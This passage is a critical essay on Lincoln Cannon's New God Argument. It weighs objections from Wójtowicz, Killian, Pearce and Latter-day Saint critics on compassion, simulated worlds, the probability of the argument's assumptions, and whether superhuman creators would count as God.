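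Wójtowicz accepts that destructive capacity will probably keep growing, but calls Cannon's reasons for inferring greater compassion "hardly convincing". He also complains that Cannon does not say what compassion would mean for superhumans. The dictionary defines compassion as sympathy for people who suffer and a wish to help them. Wójtowicz asks whether superhumans would feel this towards each other, animals or artificial intelligence, and whether it would have any value among beings who no longer suffer. Cannon agrees that the word and the steps of the argument need more explanation. He wants to base that explanation on observable behaviour rather than on emotions that nobody can inspect.

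In 2019, Cannon defined compassion as a "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals". Taken literally, this definition makes the conclusion almost trivial, because anyone who becomes more powerful gains capacity to help. A torturer who could stop at any moment also has the capacity to refrain. Cannon presumably means a tendency to behave in these ways, but it is still unclear whose goals count.

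### The record on violence

Cannon referred Vblogger to a talk by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker as evidence that people have become more benevolent. In *A History of Violence*, Pinker (2011) says that violence has declined over long stretches of time and that we may be living in our species' most peaceful period. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he explains that he includes violence by individuals, groups and institutions, from robbery and homicide to war, genocide and deliberate famines. In a 2022 chapter that Wójtowicz quotes, Cannon also wrote that violence had decreased and civil liberties had improved "as governments have become more powerful".

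Pinker acknowledges that most people do not believe violence has declined. In 2019, a friend of Cannon's questioned the idea of moral progress, saying that many people deny it and that he did not know how anyone would measure it. He suggested claiming only that superhumans would be compassionate enough to avoid destroying each other, since we have already managed that. Cannon partly agreed, but replied that the amount of compassion required will keep rising as power grows.

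Even if Pinker is right, his evidence gives Cannon limited support. Rates of murder or robbery measure violence in ordinary years, while the danger in the Compassion Argument is a rare catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, which could follow a century of falling crime. Violence can also decline because people fear the police, without anyone becoming more compassionate. And if it declined as governments became more powerful, the evidence may favour concentrated power as the cause of peace, whereas Cannon needs the cause to be compassion among people who share power.

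### Equals and creations

Cannon's game theory applies to minds that can harm one another. People in a simulation cannot harm whoever runs it, and a civilization that starts a new universe may have nothing to fear from anyone inside. Cannon wrote in 2019 that when one intelligence is considerably more powerful than another, it is "much harder if not impossible to predict" whether it will cooperate or conquer. A creator is far more powerful than its creations, so a superhuman civilization might be peaceful and generous at home and still treat the worlds it makes as experiments.

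Joshua Fox raised a similar problem in the talk that Cannon discussed in 2010. Fox distinguished "instrumental" benevolence, which depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, from "axiomatic" benevolence, which comes from a mind's own goals. He used our treatment of horses, which have little ability to punish or reward us, to show the limits of instrumental benevolence. He concluded that we should design benevolence into superintelligence rather than expect it to appear by itself. Cannon agreed completely with that conclusion but thought the example too narrow, given the growing influence of the animal rights movement. The movement shows that people can care about the powerless, but it is no evidence that equal power produces compassion, because horses did not gain that concern by becoming our equals.

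Two abandoned versions of the argument include reasons why creators might treat us well. In the 2008 version, they might do so because they fear their own creators, and in the 2014 version, because they share our experiences. Cannon also suggested in 2019 that making new creators could help keep power decentralized. A civilization that expected its creations to become its equals would have some reason to treat them well. That reason would be weaker for creatures who die long before their civilization becomes powerful, and it would disappear if the creators could switch the world off before then.

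### The problem of suffering

Killian argues that a compassionate creator would not make a world like ours. Cannon replies that such a world may be necessary to produce compassionate creators.

Cannon had developed this reply in 2012, after Hank Pellissier, the managing director of the IEET, called God cruel. In *Becoming God Can Be Cruel and Irrational*, Cannon (2012) answered that nothing justifies the evil we observe, but something might justify the *risk* of evil. Parents accept that risk when they have children, and so do people who try to develop artificial life. In *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?*, Cannon (2012) added that a world with opportunities for good but no risk of evil makes no sense to him. Given how great the evils around us are, he argues, a compassionate creator cannot have been aiming merely to provide basic opportunities for good. The only aim he finds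 compatible with these evils is to produce new compassionate creators who are independent of their maker, not extensions of it. This requires the maker to let go gradually, as parents do while a child grows up.

The comparison with parents is imperfect. Parents do not design the world their children enter, and they pull a toddler away from a fire. A civilization that emulates its own evolutionary history also knows that this history contains predators, plagues and wars, so suffering is a certainty rather than a risk. Cannon's reply concerns those who can become creators, but animals suffered on Earth for hundreds of millions of years before there were any people. Cannon expects a future resurrection, which might give people who died young another opportunity, but it would not explain why the animals had to suffer.

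Cannon also points out that the problem of evil is weaker against a God with limited creative capacity than against an all-powerful one. How much this helps depends on how the creators made our world. Someone who started a universe might be unable to intervene in it later, whereas someone running a simulation could presumably edit it. The creators of version 3.0 would be especially hard to excuse, since they would share the pain of their creations. Cannon wrote in 2019 that he would become an atheist again if he came to believe that some universal best state was possible, because he would lose his explanation for suffering and knows no other ethical reason for intentionally making a world with so much of it.

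### Would compassionate civilizations create fewer worlds?

If superhumans are much more compassionate than we are, they might adopt the ethical ban on ancestor simulations that Bostrom considered in 2003. Pearce argues for abstaining in more detail. He says that unless computing power is infinite, every simulation of our history uses resources that could have run a paradise. He also argues that "running an ancestor simulation" sounds plausible only until someone describes it as recreating Auschwitz, slavery and torture. He expects greater intelligence to include greater empathy, and finds it inconceivable that beings who understood such suffering would choose to repeat it.

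Pearce considers the reply that most people value their lives despite the suffering, so simulators might think the good outweighs the bad. He answers that we care for children with genetic diseases but do not set out to create more of them. If Pearce is right, superhumans' compassion is a reason to reject the Fecundity Assumption, so one half of the New God Argument undermines the other. Cannon's answer to the problem of suffering would avoid this conflict, because if only worlds like ours can produce new compassionate creators, then compassionate civilizations have a motive to make many such worlds.

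A ban would be much harder to enforce in a civilization with no central authority than under a singleton. Cannon suggested in 2019 that other intelligences would band together against any that tried to minimize the making of new creators. But decentralization would also let callous civilizations make as many worlds as they liked.

Callous creators could then account for most created worlds even if they were rare. Suppose 90 compassionate civilizations make one world each and 10 callous ones make 100 each. The callous civilizations make 1,000 of the 1,090 worlds, or about 92%. Most civilizations are compassionate, as the Compassion Argument predicts, but the inhabitants of a typical created world have a callous maker. With the same mix of civilizations, the callous ones would make most of the worlds if each made more than nine times as many as each compassionate one.

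If the compassionate civilizations made 100 worlds each and the callous ones made one each, over 99% of created worlds would have compassionate makers. The result depends on which kind of civilization has the stronger motive to create. In 2019 Cannon compared emulating our history to cosmology, archaeology and family history, and suggested that superhumans would find such emulation useful whatever their ultimate goals. Callous civilizations would then also have a motive to create, and no moral objection to doing so.

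## Is the reasoning valid, and does it lead to God?

A reader who grants all five of Cannon's assumptions must still check that the conclusions follow from them. Wójtowicz did this by rewriting the version of the argument in Cannon's 2022 book chapter in logical notation. He found the deductions correct, provided that "probably" means a probability above 50%.

### What "probably" has to mean

Both halves of the argument work by elimination, so each assumption about our future has to rule out its opposite. If "probably" means a chance above 50%, then "superhumans probably will decentralize power" rules out "they probably won't." Wójtowicz contrasts this meaning with a survey by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin of the numbers people attach to such words. Most respondents put "probably" between 75% and 80%, but answers ranged from 45% to 85%. Someone who used "probably" for chances as low as 45%,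 and who thought the chances of decentralization were exactly even, could say both that superhumans probably will decentralize power and that they probably won't. The assumption of decentralization would then not rule out a singleton, and the conclusion about compassion would not follow.

In his reply of May 2025, Cannon called this clarification "true, important, but not problematic". He added that the argument becomes stronger the more probable one finds its assumptions. The threshold does little damage to his argument, since few people would call a 45% chance probable.

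The 2022 text stated without qualification that humanity will not become extinct before evolving into superhumanity, so Wójtowicz gave survival a probability of 1. Version 4.0 says only that we "probably" will not become extinct. This is much easier to believe, but it makes Courage depend on the 50% threshold too.

### Valid but uncertain

If someone is 80% confident in each of the five assumptions and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 90% confidence in each, it is about 59%. Each half of the argument uses only three assumptions, and the chance that all three are true is about 51% with 80% confidence in each and 73% with 90%.

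These figures are minimums for the conclusions, which could be true even if some of the assumptions were false. For example, humanity might die out next century in a world that another civilization made. The figures also require the assumptions to be independent. If no two of them could be false together, the probability that all five are true would be zero at 80% confidence in each, and 50% at 90% confidence.

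The Simulation Assumption is stronger than Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom argues that at least one of his three alternatives is *true*, whereas Cannon assumes that at least one is *probable*. Someone who divides their confidence evenly among extinction, abstinence and simulation, as Bostrom thought sensible in 2003, can accept Bostrom's claim but must reject Cannon's, because they give none of the three a probability above 50%.

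The difference matters even to readers who accept Courage and Fecundity. Suppose a reader finds both assumptions probable, giving a 60% chance that civilizations like ours generally survive and, if they do, a 60% chance that they generally make many worlds. The chance of both is 36%, so on Birch's version of the simulation argument, this reader need be only about 36% confident that anyone created our world. If the two probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 71% to bring the result above 50%.

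A similar problem affects the God Conclusion, which joins two claims, each qualified by "probably". Suppose there is a 60% chance that superhuman civilizations would be more compassionate than we are and a 60% chance that one of them created our world. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 36%. If each tends to be true when the other is false, it could be as low as 20%. To guarantee a better than even chance that both are true, the two probabilities must add up to more than 150%, as they do if each exceeds 75%.

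Version 4.0 avoids a formal mistake here by keeping the claims separate, but it never concludes that our world probably has a compassionate creator. In his 2010 talk, Cannon did say that we should trust that "posthumans more benevolent than us created our world". According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Simulation Hypothesis*, the idea of a simulated world can establish a creator's power and knowledge but not benevolence, and the New God Argument addresses that gap. It does so only partly, because even if both halves of the God Conclusion were certain, our creators could be among the exceptions, like the callous minority that makes most of the worlds in the earlier example.

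### Reasons to trust in survival

In *Courage Assumption*, Cannon gives the same reason for trust as in 2008, which is that practical work can help make such a future real. In version 4.0, he says we may have practical or moral reasons to trust the assumption as long as we do not know it to be false.

Timothy Killian calls this an argument from ignorance, which treats a statement as true because nobody has shown it to be false. The charge is too strong, because Cannon uses our ignorance only to show that trust is permissible, and recommends it for practical and moral reasons. But those reasons support making an effort, not a probability above 50%, so Killian's objection does apply to the word "probably".

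Cannon has also argued that nobody can avoid faith. In *Dynamic Faith in Pancritical Rationalism*, Cannon (2011) reported saying that science depends on trust in causality, in non-contradiction and in nature being uniform across space and time. The transhumanist philosopher Max More told him that this was "just not true". Pancritical rationalists hold that people can keep every belief open to criticism, including their belief in reason, and so need not take anything on faith. Even if Cannon is right about science, the comparison gives little support to Courage, because everyone has to rely on causality in daily life, while most people manage without any opinion on whether their descendants will be superhuman.

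The scope of Courage is also unclear. Wójtowicz asks whether a small all-round gain in intelligence would make our descendants superhuman, and whether humanity would count as extinct if it evolved into something else. Humanity could also stagnate. Cannon wrote in 2022 that it "probably will stagnate or destroy itself" unless it becomes more compassionate, but his formal list of alternatives includes only extinction.

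Suppose our descendants stay at roughly our level for ten million years and then die out. They will have become extinct before becoming superhuman, so Courage must rule out a long, comfortable future that ends in extinction as well as an early catastrophe. If they instead stagnate and never die out, Courage is literally true even though they never become superhuman, and the other assumptions about what we will do "as a superhuman civilization" do not apply. Cannon could avoid this problem by assuming outright that we will probably become superhuman, but that would be harder to defend with examples like the asteroid, which concern only survival.

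### From our future to our past

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that people who expect to recover take their medicine more regularly, and so recover more often. This gives her a good reason to be hopeful. She is likely to recover only if her tumour is benign, but her hope is no evidence that it is, because the tumour was benign or malignant before she started hoping. In the same way, trusting in our future might help bring it about, but it cannot affect whether someone created our world.

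Cannon can reply that he is asking only for consistency. If the patient really believes that she will probably recover, and that a malignant tumour would probably kill her, she should also believe that the tumour is probably benign. Similarly, Cannon concludes only that if we trust in our superhuman potential, we should also trust in what may qualify as God. This is a fair demand on anyone who believes that our success is probable. But the patient could also act optimistically and leave the estimate of her chances to the doctor. In the same way, a transhumanist could work for humanity's survival without claiming that it is more likely than not, and would then not be committed to a creator.

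If the argument is sound, consistency also means that someone with strong independent reasons to doubt that anyone created our world should become less confident in our future. Cannon accepted something close to this in 2010, when he said that our trust in posthumans "probably is vain unless they already exist". A transhumanist who accepts the argument but cannot believe in a creator may therefore lose some courage.

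The philosopher Randolph Feezell distinguishes two kinds of practical reason for believing in God. Pascal's wager concerns the long-term benefits of a true belief, while arguments in the tradition of William James hold that believers may be better off now whether or not God exists. Cannon describes a benefit of the second kind in *Still Insane for Believing the Simulation Hypothesis* (2019). He says that he had lost his faith in God, that the simulation hypothesis led to its return, and that he might otherwise have left his church. His experience answers critics who say the hypothesis makes no practical difference, but he would have had the same benefit even if nobody had created the world.

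Immanuel Kant provides a closer precedent. The Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Arguments in favour of theism* explains that Kant thought practical reason justifies faith in God, so that rejecting theism would be morally wrong. He argued that morality requires us to pursue a world in which virtue and happiness go together, and that only God could make this achievable. Cannon's creators have a different role, since we could become superhuman without their help. They are part of the argument only because our success would suggest that others had succeeded before us, and a moral duty to try does not make that any more likely.

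### Descendants and creators

Wójtowicz also objects to the argument as a whole. He says that the Courage Assumption and the conclusion about creation cannot both be true, because the first has superhumanity coming from humanity and the second has the reverse. He adds that the argument is circular, because if superhumanity is God, anyone who accepts the Courage Assumption has already accepted that God exists.

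Cannon replied to both at once, saying that Wójtowicz had misunderstood "generational recursion". Humans can be both ancestors and descendants, and superhuman civilizations can exist both before and after us. This fully answers the first objection. A woman can have a human mother and a human daughter without contradiction. Wójtowicz saw that Cannon might mean that an earlier humanity produced our creators, but still thought the two statements contradicted each other. Cannon's terms contributed to the mistake, since in 2022 he defined superhumanity as a descendant of "humanity" and used the words "humanity" and "superhumanity" for every generation.

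Cannon's argument is not circular, because the Courage Assumption concerns a civilization that does not exist yet and the conclusion concerns one that existed before our world did. The charge of circularity has more force against some of his other writing. In the summary of one article listed with *Courage Assumption*, he says that we imagine God when we imagine better minds and a better world, and that faith in such a future is the kind "that becomes God". If God is what we might become, then trusting in our future is already faith in God, and the reasoning about creation adds nothing to it.

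### Would such creators be God?

Classical theists believe in one uncreated, all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being on whom everything else depends. The creators in the New God Argument evolved, work within laws they did not make, may be numerous and may no longer exist. They need only be more compassionate than we are, which is far short of perfect goodness. A classical theist could accept the whole God Conclusion and still believe that God made these creators.

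This comparison does not refute Cannon's official claim, which is only that such creators may qualify as God in some religions. In 2010 he used Mormonism as his example, quoting Joseph Smith and two other early presidents of the church, Wilford Woodruff and Lorenzo Snow. Woodruff taught that God is progressing in knowledge and power without end. Snow prophesied that children now making worlds out of mud will one day organize real ones as gods.

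In 2025 Cannon went further and called his concept an authentic characterization of theosis, which he said survives as exaltation in Mormonism and as divinization in Catholicism. The comparison with Catholicism is misleading. Catholics believe that people can come to share in God's life through grace, but unlike some Mormons, they do not believe that God was once a creature who became divine in the same way.

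Wójtowicz tests the identification of superhumanity with God by replacing "superhumanity" with "God" in the 2022 text. One assumption then reads that humanity will not become extinct before evolving into God, and another that God would probably have more decentralized destructive capacity than humanity has. Many Mormons would accept the first, but the second is odd in any religion because it describes how a population distributes its weapons. This shows that the Compassion Argument is about a society rather than a person.

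Cannon has promised to explain in secular terms why superhuman compassionate creators deserve to be called God. He plans to discuss their creative superiority, advantage in knowledge and ethical authority, and says that such a God would be worthy of trust and emulation. Creative superiority follows easily from the power to make worlds, and the advantage in knowledge follows easily from superhuman intelligence. Ethical authority is harder to establish, because a being can be more powerful and somewhat kinder than we are without having any right to our obedience.

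### Must atheists distrust our potential?

In version 4.0, Cannon writes that atheism "may entail distrust in our compassionate and creative superhuman potential". The reasoning is that anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one of its assumptions. But only Courage, Decentralization and Fecundity are about our potential. An atheist can trust humanity completely and still reject Alignment, perhaps because a peaceful civilization might depend on deterrence instead of compassion, or reject Simulation, perhaps because humans might be the first to make worlds.

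Rejecting Fecundity need not express distrust either. David Pearce thinks highly of our descendants' potential, and expects them to be too kind to recreate our history and repeat its suffering.

Atheists can also accept the God Conclusion and deny that it has anything to do with God, as Dawkins does when he distinguishes gods from godlike aliens by their origin. Cannon (2011) gives another example in *Sam Harris Asks, Should we be Mormons in the Matrix?*. After learning of the simulation argument, Harris, a well-known critic of religion, wrote that our simulated cosmos "might be every bit as ridiculous as Joseph Smith said it was", and he could entertain that possibility without becoming a theist.

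In the Mormon Transhumanist Association's 2014 survey of its members, 59% of respondents believed in God, 21% were agnostics and 13% were atheists, though only about 14% of members replied. The survey suggests that people who reject God can be committed to humanity's superhuman potential, but it does not refute Cannon's claim, because these atheists might hold inconsistent beliefs. Cannon's "may" is accurate, since an atheist who accepts Alignment and Simulation, and who would count compassionate creators as God, must doubt one of the other three assumptions.

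### Latter-day Saint criticism

The most detailed Mormon criticism of Cannon is Gregory Smith's *What is Mormon Transhumanism? And is it Mormon?* (2018), from the Interpreter Foundation, which publishes scholarship by members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Smith, a family doctor on the foundation's board, reviews Cannon's 2015 article in *Theology and Science* but never mentions the New God Argument, although version 3.1 of it appears in that article.

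Smith mainly criticizes a different argument, in which Cannon concludes that Mormonism requires transhumanism. Cannon reasons that God commands people to use the means he has provided, that science and technology are among those means, and that God's work is to help people attain godhood, which includes a glorified immortal body. He infers that God commands people to use science and technology to give each other such bodies. Smith replies that poison and nuclear weapons are technology too, so we would have to ask which technologies God approves of. He also says that Christ has already secured everyone's resurrection, so no research programme is needed to achieve it.

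Some of Smith's theology still bears on the New God Argument. He accepts that people can attain exaltation, but through covenants, church ordinances and the grace of God, so on his view a civilization could become superhuman without coming any closer to godhood. He holds that only the atonement of Christ can change sinful human nature, whereas Cannon expects greater compassion to come from sharing power. Smith also argues that a mind includes a finer "spirit matter" that scientists cannot detect or copy into a computer. If he is right, a computer simulation of human brains would contain no people, though a civilization could still seed a planet with life. These objections would persuade only readers who share Smith's understanding of scripture, and they do not affect the argument's validity.

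Cannon responded in the comments with two sentences, calling the review a mischaracterization and telling readers to look at the original paper. One commenter found this too cryptic and asked him to explain, and another said he should answer Smith's arguments and evidence. Other members of the association wrote longer comments. Matt Howe objected that Smith had judged the group by one article, and Smith pointed out that he had expressly limited his review to it. Christopher Bradford, then the association's president, denied that transhumanists think all technology is good.

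The foundation had hoped to publish both sides. Daniel Peterson (2018) explained on his blog that a president of the association had been expected to contribute a paper in favour of Mormon transhumanism, but a new job and a move left him too busy to write it. Peterson said that Cannon could comment at up to 5,000 characters or submit a full article for review.

The Latter-day Saint philosopher Blake Ostler has criticized the simulation hypothesis, which is closer to the Creation Argument. On a podcast, he compared the hypothesis to the idea that each of us is a brain in a vat, and called it meaningless because no experience could prove or disprove it. Cannon replied in 2019 that a computed world need not be less real than the world it copies, just as he is no less real than his parents. He also said that scientists can test narrow versions of the hypothesis and have ruled some out, but conceded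 that nobody can directly falsify the general idea.

That concession matters more for the New God Argument, because its conclusion covers worlds made by any method. Cannon still calls the argument empirical, arguing that future or non-human observers might verify or falsify its assumptions and conclusions. Such observers could find out whether humanity survived and what it did with its power, but it is much harder to think of an observation that would show that no superhuman civilization created our world.
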